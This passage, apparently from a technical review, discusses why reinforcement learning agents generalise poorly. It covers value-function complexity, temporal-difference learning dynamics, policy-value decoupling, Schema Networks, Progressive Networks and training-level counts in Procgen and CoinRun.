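The number of pieces matters because common neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 of them. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A policy network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many units. So would a network that learns Q, because with two actions a policy has at most twice as many pieces as the Q-function it is derived from.

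A planner can use a much simpler Q. It uses the model to add up the rewards of the next k steps for each possible sequence of actions, and uses Q only to estimate the rewards after that. Dong and colleagues show that a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal play, so each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces needed. For H = 10, three steps reduce it from 2,048 to 256. Intuitively, after k shifts the decisive digit is k places further left, where a coarser function can distinguish its values. Planning takes more computation, however, because a planner that tries every sequence has to examine 2^k times as many.

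This task is contrived, so the researchers also generated tasks at random, with H = 10 and dynamics with at most four pieces. Of 1,000 such tasks, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one random task whose best policy had 765 pieces, DQN fell short of the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model to DQN's value function brought the return close to the optimum.

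All of this concerns what a network can represent in a single task that stays the same between training and test, so the result is only indirectly relevant to transfer. A function with more pieces probably takes more data to learn and is more prone to error on new states, but the theorem doesn't establish either effect.

A value function can also be simpler than a model of the environment. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict and have no effect on reward. If Breakout had a television programme playing behind the bricks, a full one-step model would have to predict the programme, while a value function could ignore it. They also did not find a realistic environment whose optimal Q-function was too complex for a sufficiently large network. In each of several robot tasks they tried, a model-free algorithm with enough data matched the best known performance.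 Planning sped up learning on these tasks but did not improve performance once learning had converged.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, object that this class of tasks is too restrictive and that counting pieces is not a general measure of complexity. They measure complexity by the size of a logic circuit with a fixed number of layers. In their simplest example, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the agent earns a reward when every bit is 0. Small circuits can compute the transitions and the reward. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of 1s is even, so computing the value function requires determining whether that number is even, and no circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can do that for long rows.

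They also trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to fit the Q-function, the rewards and the transitions in five simulated robot tasks. The error was consistently much larger for the Q-function than for the rewards or transitions. This is compatible with what Dong and colleagues found, since a function that is hard for a small network to fit can be manageable for a large one. But the Q-function in the test was learned by an algorithm, so some of its complexity may have come from that algorithm's errors.

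The bit-flipping task complicates the general argument because its value function is hard, but a good policy, flipping any two bits that are 1, is easy. So a policy isn't always as complex as the returns that train it. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with two families of tasks. The first has a hard logic puzzle built into it. Checking a finished answer is easy, but choosing the best moves amounts to solving the puzzle, so the model is simple while the policy and the value function are both hard. The second encodes the evaluation of a logic circuit, and only its value function is hard. They suggest a possible hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, then the policy, then the value function. This hierarchy is based on constructed cases, and the television example shows that it can't hold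 for every task.

### What temporal-difference learning does to a network

A value function is complicated, and the way it is learned may also harm generalisation. DQN and most other deep reinforcement learning algorithms use temporal-difference learning, in which the target for each estimate includes γ times the estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends, then moves each estimate towards the return that followed. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods correct different errors first.

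If every estimate is too high by c, the temporal-difference target is too high by γc, so the update corrects for an error of only (1−γ)c. If the estimates instead alternate between too high and too low by c from one step to the next, the update corrects for an error of (1+γ)c. With γ = 0.99, these errors are 0.01c and 1.99c, so temporal-difference learning corrects broad, smooth errors much more slowly than jagged ones.

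More generally, for a table of values and a fixed policy, each pattern of error shrinks with training time t in proportion to

e^(−t(1 − γλ))

where λ describes how the pattern varies from one step to the next. It is 1 for a constant error and −1 for one that alternates. Under Monte Carlo learning, every pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). At t = 1, again with γ = 0.99, temporal-difference learning has removed about 86% of an alternating error and 1% of a constant one, while Monte Carlo learning has removed 63% of both.

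Smooth patterns are the most likely to carry over to new states. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network which has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states early in training learns to treat each state separately. To test this, they updated a network on one sampled step at a time and recorded how much each update changed its predictions at the other sampled states. They then estimated how many independent patterns these changes contained, which they call the update rank. The rank is as high as possible for a lookup table, where each update changes one entry, and 1 for a model with a single parameter, where every update changes the predictions in the same pattern.

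DQN's update rank on Atari games started low and was markedly higher after five million frames, at least in games with frequent rewards. Without rewards it stayed low, as the theory predicts. The researchers also compared policies with value functions on Procgen, using 10 training levels per game. When the two had separate networks, the value network had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and policy networks had the lowest. Some policy networks later overtook the value network.

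They tested distillation as a remedy, training a fresh network to imitate the finished one. The new network never has to fit the early, jagged targets. In four Atari games, they trained the original agents for 50 million frames and gave the imitators as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million. Imitators that copied the agent's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of the four games, and adding noise to the image changed their choice of action less often. On Procgen, imitators of PPO agents scored clearly higher than the originals on unseen levels in five games: BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber.

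These results are stronger evidence against temporal-difference learning than against learning long-run return. Monte Carlo learning also estimates long-run return, and the analysis found no such bias in it. The distilled policies generalise better than the originals, even though they copy policies that were trained for high return. The researchers attribute part of this improvement to the network's targets, which stay fixed during distillation but keep changing in ordinary training.

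Avoiding the bias may make temporal-difference learning less stable, because weak generalisation between states helps to stabilise it. In a small test with 50 states arranged in a circle and γ = 0.99, a method that spread each update over many states diverged under temporal-difference learning but not under Monte Carlo learning.

### Separating the policy from the value function

If learning values makes a network less useful for other purposes, one remedy is to give the policy a separate network. The agent still learns long-run return, so this remedy tests a weaker claim than the one the corridor example illustrates. Most of the evidence also comes from Procgen, where the test levels have the same rules and goal as the training levels.

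*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the problem with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game that pays 10 for reaching a goal on the right. Both levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the opening positions have different values, about 7.9 and 6.1 if γ were 0.99. Nothing useful on the screen shows how long each level is, but the backgrounds differ, so a network can learn to predict the values by memorising which background belongs to which level. If the policy uses the same network, it also gets these features, which are meaningless in a new level.

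Agents with two separate networks, the obvious fix, hardly learned at all in earlier experiments that Raileanu and Fergus cite. The feedback that trains a policy is sparse and noisy, and predicting values helps the network find useful features. The method they propose, DAAC, therefore has the policy network predict advantages as well as choose actions. An advantage is relative to the state's value, so it should depend less on how much of the level remains. An extended version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network so that its features don't indicate which of two frames from an episode came first, since that order could reveal the length of the level.

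They compared these methods with PPO, which used one network for both jobs, and with phasic policy gradient (PPG). PPG separates the networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values too, while keeping its choice of actions nearly the same. The scores are averages over the 16 Procgen games, scaled separately for training and test levels so that PPO scores 100 on each.

| Method | What the policy network also learns | Training levels | Full range of levels |
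|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | values | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | values, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | advantages, with the order of frames hidden | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did better than PPG on the test and worse in training, as one would expect if learning values encourages memorisation. The researchers claim that DAAC and IDAAC beat every other method on both, but their figures show PPG ahead in training. In four games, they also tried separate networks with value prediction in place of advantage prediction, and a single network that predicted both. Neither did as well as DAAC. Still, PPG's test score is far above PPO's, so training a policy network on values can't always be harmful.

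Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that those with less accurate value predictions did better on new levels. But training on more levels both teaches a better policy and makes value predictions less accurate, because more levels are harder to memorise. The correlation would probably appear even if sharing a network did no harm.

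Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what policy and value networks encode. They imagine an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, it needs to know only whether the current part is faulty, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are left. The results of separating PPO's networks in Procgen fit this example. Compared with a shared network, the policy network carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the value network carried 35% more. The separated agent also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the benefit doesn't come from size.

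Two of their findings fit the original explanation less well. First, separating the policy and value networks improved PPO on both training and test levels, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference, so separation may account for more of DAAC's success than its designers thought. Second, the separated policy network carried 37% more information about values than the shared one, even though it was never trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collects, because the value network influences policy updates, and those updates lead the agent to situations that are more informative about value.

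So the harm seems to come from information tied to particular levels, whether or not it concerns return. This would also explain PPG's success. Training the policy network on values helped when each batch of data was large and varied, because what the network can learn from such a batch has to hold across many levels. Dynamics prediction, which is close to what the one-step view recommends, also helped with such batches. It significantly improved PPG and a close relative, but not PPO, which uses smaller batches.

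*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different way values can mislead a policy, even when the two use separate networks. Suppose an easy level and a hard level look the same at some point, and training visits them equally often. In the easy level, the better of two actions earns 1 and the worse earns 0.9. In the hard level, the same better action earns 0.2 and the worse earns 0. Once the agent mostly chooses well, a value function that can't tell the levels apart predicts about 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2. Training then reinforces the worse action in the easy level, because its advantage appears to be 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and discourages the better action in the hard level, because its advantage appears to be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

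These errors cancel out on average, and in the simplified setting that Liu and colleagues analyse, the agent still learns the best policy. But its learning is more erratic, and real training stops after a fixed budget, which may be before the agent gets there. To fix this, they give the value network, but not the policy, the identity of the current level. The agent doesn't need the value network after training, so it can still play unseen levels.

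A value network with a separate output for each training level raised the average normalised return on 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game by 40.8%, and a version that rescales shared features for each level raised it by 21.2%. With separate outputs, the score rose from 4.44 to 8.97 in BossFight and from 7.96 to 13.10 in StarPilot, but fell slightly in Heist and Plunder. Separate outputs also raised returns on the training levels by 24.2%, so part of the gain on unseen levels comes from learning the games better.

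In this method, the value function becomes more specific to the training levels, yet the policy transfers better. This suggests that level-specific values do harm only when they reach the policy. A test on BipedalWalker, in which a simulated robot crosses rough terrain, supports this interpretation. When only the value network received the terrain's identity, the return on unseen terrains rose from 90.7 to 190.4 with separate outputs. When the policy received the same information, returns collapsed on both training and unseen terrains.

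## Schema Networks: learning causes and planning with them

Most of these remedies keep the policy network and change how it learns. Kansky and colleagues, then at Vicarious, replaced it with the Schema Network, a system that learns short rules about what happens in the next step, for example that a ball bounces off a brick. It chooses actions by searching these rules for a route to a reward. After training on a small version of Breakout, it played several altered versions well with no further training. The Schema Network is probably the best-known case for learning local causes instead of a policy.

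### Entities, schemas and templates

A Schema Network needs a vision system to turn each frame into a list of entities. Every entity has the same set of attributes, each either on or off. In the Breakout experiments, each entity was a single pixel of an object, and its 53 attributes showed which part of the object it belonged to: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for the ball and one for walls. Only one attribute was on for each entity.

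A schema is a rule that predicts an attribute or a reward one step ahead. It has a list of preconditions, which are attributes of the entity itself or of its neighbours, and sometimes an action. The prediction applies only when all the preconditions hold, so a schema is a logical AND. If we give the ball an extra attribute for its direction, the rules for hitting a brick or a wall could look like this:

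- ball here AND moving up AND brick directly above → ball moves down next
- ball here AND moving up AND wall directly above → ball moves down next
- ball here AND moving up AND brick directly above → reward of 1 next

Two of these rules predict the same event, a ball that moves down. The network joins such rules with an OR, so the event happens if at least one of them applies. When the inputs are uncertain, AND multiplies the probabilities of the preconditions, and OR gives

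1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the separate schemas. Keeping the causes apart is useful for planning, because an agent that wants an event to happen can try each of its causes in turn.

Most things in Breakout stay where they are, and it would be wasteful to learn a rule for each of them. A self-transition does this job. It keeps an entity in place unless a schema predicts a move:

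self-transition = (entity is at this position now) AND NOT (any schema moves it elsewhere)

The entity is then at a given position in the next step if either a schema or the self-transition predicts it.

The system learns templates, which Kansky and colleagues call ungrounded schemas. A template refers to relative positions, such as "directly above", and the network makes a copy of it for every entity, place and time step. One template therefore covers every brick on the screen, including those the agent has never hit. Raising the paddle by a few pixels should also do little harm, because the rule for a bounce refers to the pixel below the ball, whichever row that is. By contrast, in the standard A3C network of Mnih and colleagues, the image features feed into a layer with separate weights for each position, so what the network learns about a paddle in one row need not carry over to another.

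### How the network learns its schemas

Learning a schema is a prediction problem. For each entity and time step, let x be a list of 0s and 1s that records which attributes of the entity and its neighbours are on, together with the action. Let w be a list of the same length with a 1 for each precondition of a schema. Then

(1 − x) · w

counts the preconditions that do not hold. The schema applies when the count is 0.

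The ideal set of schemas would minimise

(share of wrong predictions) + C × (total number of preconditions)

where the constant C sets how much simplicity is worth. Nobody can find the exact minimum except in very small environments. If the neighbours were only the eight surrounding pixels, a schema could draw on 9 × 53 = 477 attributes, which allows more than 10¹⁴³ different lists of preconditions.

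Kansky and colleagues therefore add schemas one at a time. The algorithm picks an event that the current schemas fail to predict. It then looks for a new schema that predicts this event, covers as many similar events as possible and never predicts an event that didn't happen. A second search removes every precondition the schema doesn't need. Both searches are linear programs, optimisation problems that computers solve quickly. To put the problem in this form, the algorithm lets the entries of w take any value between 0 and 1. Most of the solutions consist of 0s and 1s anyway, and a further search rounds off the rest.

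Suppose the agent has seen four situations and has to learn when it will earn a reward:

| Situation | Ball moving up | Brick above ball | Red above ball | Paddle to the left | Reward next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The algorithm starts from situation 1, so the preconditions can only come from "moving up", "brick" and "red". The schema must include "moving up" to avoid a false alarm in situation 4, and "brick" or "red" to avoid one in situation 3. Only "brick" also fits situation 2, so the result is "moving up AND brick above", with no condition on colour.

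If all the bricks in training had been red, the rule "moving up AND red above" would have been just as short and accurate. As with the coin in CoinRun, the algorithm identifies the right cause only if the training data include cases where that cause and the features that usually accompany it occur separately.

Because no rule may produce false alarms, the training data also can't contain contradictions. If an enemy turns left half the time and right half the time in the same situation, any rule that predicts its next move will sometimes be wrong. Kansky and colleagues remove such cases before learning starts. The formulas for AND and OR can handle probabilities, but the learned rules are all deterministic.

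Whether a schema captures a cause also depends on how the agent behaved while it collected the data. During training, the agent chooses actions by planning with the schemas it has so far, and occasionally acts at random. Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built their own version of the system and found that some of its schemas listed an action as a precondition when the action made no difference. If an agent usually presses left while the ball is flying left, pressing left can look like part of why the ball moves. Such a schema makes correct predictions until the agent does something else. The researchers changed their planner to work around these schemas.

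### How it plans

To plan, the system links copies of its schemas across the next T time steps and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a reward. It starts with a forward pass, which marks every event that could happen under some choice of actions. This pass is quick, but it also marks some events that can't happen. For example, if an entity can reach position A or position B by a certain time, but not both, the pass would still mark a reward that requires both.

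The planner then takes the earliest positive reward that looks possible and works backwards. Suppose the reward comes from a brick that the ball could hit in step 12. To hit it, the ball has to leave the paddle at a certain angle in step 5, so the part of the paddle that produces that angle must be under the ball by then. If the paddle is now three cells too far to the right, three of the actions before step 5 have to be "left". When two requirements conflict, the planner goes back and tries another cause. If no plan works, it moves on to the next reward.

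Once the planner has a plan for a positive reward, it tries to prevent as many negative rewards as it can without giving up the positive one. If it finds no reachable positive reward, it starts from the earliest negative one. The agent carries out the plan, then plans again from the new state.

The planner counts every reward within its window of T steps in full and ignores any beyond it, whereas the discounted return reduces a reward's weight gradually with delay. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Mnih and colleagues used for A3C, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value and one 300 steps away for 5%. The planner also takes the earliest reward without comparing sizes, so it would choose 1 point in five steps over 10 points in six. This does little harm in Breakout if every good brick is worth the same.

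A fixed planning window can leave the agent with no reward within reach. In some of Gorodetskiy and colleagues' episodes, the agent cleared a path through the bricks to the top wall and then stopped planning because the next possible reward was too far ahead. A learned value function would help, as it did for Dong, Luo and Ma's short-range planner.

### The Breakout tests

Kansky and colleagues wrote their own version of Breakout and several variants of it. Besides the variants with a raised paddle and a wall in the middle of the screen, they made Random Target, in which a group of bricks disappears when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else. Juggling has no bricks, and the agent has to keep three balls in play; a perfect player would score 0.

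The Schema Network trained for 100,000 frames on a miniature version of the game, so even the standard version was new to it. A3C trained for 200,000 frames on the standard version. Some A3C agents received only the image. Others also received 34 extra image layers, four marking the type of object at each pixel and 30 marking the parts of the paddle. The Schema Network had part labels for the bricks as well as the paddle, but the brick labels were irrelevant to the game.

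For the test with good and bad bricks, both systems trained for 200,000 frames on a miniature version with the colours mixed at random. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Test | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
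| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |
| Good and bad halves | −3.80 ± 7.55 | 1.55 ± 6.41 | 5.77 ± 4.30 |

The Schema Network did about as well with a raised paddle or a wall in the way as on the standard game. It almost never dropped a ball in Juggling. It can also cope with some randomness. In Random Target, it can't predict where the bricks will reappear, but it can plan a new shot once they have.

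The systems' scores differ least on the test with good and bad bricks, but this test may be the most informative about what each system learned. A third of the bricks in training were bad, so a policy that ignored colour still averaged 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per brick. Aiming at a single good brick among bad ones is also difficult, so a policy had little to gain from telling the colours apart. But a system that has to predict the next reward makes errors until it learns how colour affects reward. In the test, half of the bricks were bad, so ignoring colour earned nothing on average. A3C scored near zero, as one would expect if it had learned to hit bricks of any colour. This supports the argument for one-step learning, because predicting rewards forces a system to learn facts that don't yet affect its choices.

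### How fair the comparison was

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of an A3C score for the standard game, on which the agent was trained. Without that score, readers can't tell how much A3C's performance fell when the game changed. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a company post about the work, describes the A3C agent in its videos as an expert at the original game. But 200,000 frames is very little training by usual standards. Mnih and colleagues plotted A3C's progress on Atari games in units of four million frames, and most of the Atari agents in the study with the lazy Pong opponent trained for 200 million.

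The short training may matter less than these figures suggest, since Vicarious' game was simpler than Atari's. In the experiment with good and bad bricks, Kansky and colleagues report that both systems had stopped improving after 200,000 frames. They also averaged only the best two of A3C's five runs, but all five of the Schema Network's. This favours A3C, although the need for it suggests that A3C's training was unreliable.

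Longer training doesn't protect A3C from small changes either. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), Gamrian and Goldberg trained it on Atari's Breakout for 43 million frames, and it scored 302. They then added shapes to the screen that had no effect on the game. The score fell to 3 with a brick-sized rectangle, 2 with green lines, and 0 with a moving square or diagonal stripes.

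Gamrian and Goldberg also trained a second network to redraw the altered frames in the style of the original game. Given these redrawn frames, A3C scored between 300 and 362 with no change to its policy. So the policy still worked, and the failure came from how the network processed the altered images. The scores of 0 to 3 are therefore weaker evidence against learning policies than they first appear to be. Redrawing the frames would not solve Vicarious' version with a wall in the middle, because the agent has to aim around the wall.

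The A3C agents with extra image layers were a test of whether the entities alone could explain the Schema Network's advantage, and they remained far behind. The entities helped A3C with the raised paddle and in Juggling, but made no clear difference with the middle wall or Random Target. Vicarious and its researchers interpreted this comparison differently. In the paper, the researchers conclude that entities can improve both training and generalisation in deep reinforcement learning, and credit them with part of the Schema Network's success. In its post, the company says they brought A3C only a minor improvement. Each interpretation fits the results on some of the variations.

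This comparison makes it unlikely that A3C failed only because it lacked information about objects, but it can't show which other difference mattered. The Schema Network predicts single steps, applies the same short rules everywhere on the screen and plans during the test, while A3C does none of these. A3C also received the entities as layers of an image, and its network still had to learn to treat them as objects.

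The choice of tests also favoured the Schema Network. Kansky and colleagues chose variations that changed the layout but not how objects move, so a correct one-step model stayed correct. They did not test a change like the slippery floor in the corridor, such as a ball that drifts sideways.

The Schema Network received exact entities from a separate vision system. Dileep George, one of the network's designers, said it had learned "that there are objects, and there are interactions between objects" (WIRED, quoted in Boing Boing, 2018), but it learned only the interactions. Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that their environments had no uncertainty about entities and no randomness in how they moved. The experiments therefore show that good local rules can transfer when someone has already divided the world into suitable parts, but not that the system can find those parts in an unfamiliar image.

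### Progressive Networks

The paper's other comparison was with a method built for transfer. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary network, which they call a column, and train it on one task. For the next task, they freeze its weights and add a second column with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and also that of the old column's. For the activity h of layer i in the second column, the formula is

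h_i(new) = f(W · h_{i−1}(new) + U · h_{i−1}(old))

where W and U are weights that the network learns and f sets negative values to zero. The agent can't forget the old task, because nothing changes the frozen column. The network grows with every task, however, and the agent needs to be told which task it is playing in order to use the right column.

Rusu and colleagues tested this on versions of Pong with noise, different backgrounds, a changed scale or a flipped screen. They measured the average score over all of training and set the result for a new network at 100. Progressive Networks with two columns averaged 209, against 181 for the usual method of continuing to train the old network. A version whose first column had random weights reached 134, so some of the gain came from the additional network rather than from anything it had learned about Pong. On pairs of different Atari games,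 the two-column network averaged 132, about the same as the 133 for continued training. All these figures come from the best three of 25 runs.

They also measured which parts of the old column the new one relied on. When the agent moved from ordinary Pong to a mirrored version, it reused the visual features but had to relearn most of the layer that combined them, because the ball and paddles were now in different places. A template that uses relative positions is meant to avoid this relearning.

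Kansky and colleagues trained a Progressive Network for 100,000 frames on standard Breakout and then for 45,000 frames on a version with a middle wall. The Progressive Network needed much of that second period to learn the new version, while the Schema Network played it well from the start without any further learning.

This result is weaker than the one for A3C. A new column begins with random weights, so a Progressive Network can't do anything useful on a new task without training. The comparison confirms that it lacks zero-shot transfer, which its designers never claimed for it. The short first stage may also have left the frozen column with few good features to pass on. Progressive Networks are better suited to cases where further training is possible. *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (2016), for example, used them to move robot policies from simulation to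 real machines.

### Space Invaders and Sokoban

The company post reports tests on two other kinds of game. For a home-made version of Space Invaders, the researchers added schemas that predict when objects appear and disappear, and filtered out unpredictable events before learning. They also replaced the backward search with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and favours those that have led to more reward. The original game has a maximum score of 50.

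| Version of Space Invaders | A3C | Schema Network | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 | 46.5 | −8.65 |
| One alien | 6.94 | 9.7 | 7.45 |
| Two aliens | 6.06 | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 | 45.4 | −9.19 |

The post gives A3C's score on the original game, which was close to the Schema Network's, so any later difference is unlikely to be due to poor training. With the bunkers raised, A3C lost about a fifth of its score and the Schema Network lost almost nothing. The Schema Network had a clear advantage, but A3C's score fell far less than in the Breakout tests, where it collapsed.

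In the version with one alien, random play scored 7.45, slightly more than A3C and only 2.25 points less than the Schema Network. That gap is small compared with the standard deviations of 4.21 and 6.49, so scores in this version barely distinguish skilled agents from unskilled ones. With two aliens, random play scored only 0.58, so the Schema Network's lead there is better evidence of skill.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes blocks onto targets. It is hard for planners because rewards are rare and depend on long sequences of moves. Researchers at Vicarious trained a Schema Network on small, simple puzzles and showed it solving larger ones, including one designed to challenge people. This is a good demonstration of what templates allow, since the rule for pushing a block is the same in a puzzle of any size. But the researchers report no success rate, time limit or comparison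 with another method.

### Later versions

The Delta Schema Network, by Gorodetskiy and colleagues, is the closest thing to an independent replication of Schema Networks. Like the original, it receives the type of object at every pixel. Its schemas predict only changes, with separate rules for attributes that appear and attributes that disappear. They use the last two frames so that the system can tell how the ball is moving. When a schema makes a false prediction, the system deletes it and learns a replacement.

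After training on Breakout with one ball, the system achieved a similar average score over five runs with two balls and no further training. This supports the claim that templates can carry over to additional objects. The replication is only partial, because the researchers did not repeat the tests with the raised paddle, the middle wall or the coloured bricks, and they compared the system with DQN only on the standard game. DQN needed many more steps to reach the same score, but that finding comes from a single DQN run and concerns learning speed, not transfer.

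More recent systems also use small local rules but address some of the limits of Schema Networks. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write hundreds of short programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the next step. The system weights the programs and combines their predictions as probabilities, so it can tolerate rules that are sometimes wrong. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system built from rules with preconditions and effects. It can give the probabilities of a zombie's next moves, the sort of event that Kansky and colleagues had to remove from their data.

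The need for ready-made objects has proved harder to overcome. PoE-World relies on a tool that extracts objects from Atari games. The tool was too unreliable to use unmodified, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Rules about objects can also fail when familiar objects start to behave differently. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a survival game where, in some versions, cows attack the player and stone yields diamonds. Its system stores rules in terms of roles, such as a source of some material, and interacts with each object to find out which role that object now plays. A Schema Network that had learned that hitting red bricks earns a point would instead have to learn a new rule if hitting them began to lose a point.

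## The view that agents see too few kinds of task

Schema Networks changed what an agent learns. A simpler proposal is to keep the ordinary policy network and train it on many more kinds of task. On this view, failure on altered games is the normal result of narrow training. An agent that has played only one version of Breakout has seen a single example, so its failure is no more surprising than that of an image classifier trained to recognise dogs from one photograph.

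The simplified model of Pong shows why this is plausible. Training there could not settle w, the weight that the agent gives to the ball's height b over the opponent's height e, because the two heights were always equal. Now suppose that the opponent stands still in a share p of the training games. The agent's average squared error becomes

p · (1 − w)² · [average of (e − b)² when the opponent stands still]

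For any p above zero, this is smallest at w = 1, the policy that follows the ball. A little variety is therefore enough to make following the ball the only optimal policy, although training favours it only weakly when p is small. This fits the CoinRun experiments, where moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents far better at finding it.

A second calculation shows why agents may need many levels. Suppose the agent has to choose between two actions, and the screen contains a million yes-or-no features, such as details of the background, that are unrelated to the correct choice. Each feature agrees with the correct choice in all of n training levels with probability 2^(−n). After 10 levels, about 977 of these features still predict the correct action perfectly. After 30, probably none do. Real levels involve many decisions and overlapping features, so the numbers are only illustrative.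 But a feature that the designers never separate from the correct choice, like the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, will keep predicting that choice however many levels the agent trains on.

### How many levels it takes

Procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from random numbers, lets researchers vary the number of levels with almost no extra work. For CoinRun, the program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers know which levels an agent has seen.

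*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun to separate the effect of the number of training levels from that of the amount of practice. It tested two networks, a small one with three image-processing layers and the deeper one from IMPALA. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, and for each network only the number of training levels varied. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

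| Training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the deeper network solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap almost closed. The choice of network also affects performance on new levels. After training on 500 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels, but the deeper one solved about 10 percentage points more of the new ones.

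The number of training levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In random mazes, where the agent sees only the cells around it and has to remember the rest, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92% on those mazes and 68% on new ones. The gap did not close until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

More levels can even improve performance on the training levels. In a harder variant of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. One possible explanation is that an agent can memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and that with many more it learns skills that work across levels. The researchers add that a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for hard ones.

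The same team then built Procgen, a set of 16 games, to see whether these patterns held more widely. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks again generalised better.

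Cobbe and colleagues' most relevant experiment for Atari used a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next level only when it finished the current one, roughly as in an Atari game. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An Atari agent's high score may therefore be weak evidence that it could play a slightly different version.

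### Adding variety without adding levels

Researchers can't always generate new levels, but they can alter what the agent sees in the old ones. This is data augmentation. The version in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* works as follows:

1. The game produces an image.
2. A program covers several rectangles of random size with random colours.
3. The network chooses an action from the altered image.
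4. The game carries on as usual, so the reward still depends on what is really there.

If a network relies on one patch of background, that patch will often be covered, so the network does better to use features that remain informative. With 500 training levels, covering patches raised the deeper network's performance on new CoinRun levels above the 80% or so it reached otherwise. Two other standard techniques, penalising large weights and normalising the network's internal activity, also helped. Combining all three was only slightly better than using the best one alone, so they probably correct much the same problem.

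Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these techniques. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded it for keeping its choices varied. Both methods take the agent to states it would otherwise never visit. Witty and colleagues' remedy in Amidar, which began each episode with 50 random actions, probably worked for the same reason.

Augmentation is safe only if the alteration leaves the best action unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring a frame of CoinRun swaps left and right, which can change the best action. Random recolouring would help the Boxing agents that failed when their boxer turned red, but it would stop an agent from telling good bricks from bad ones in the version of Breakout where they differ by colour. Whoever chooses the augmentation has to know in advance which features are irrelevant,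 which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

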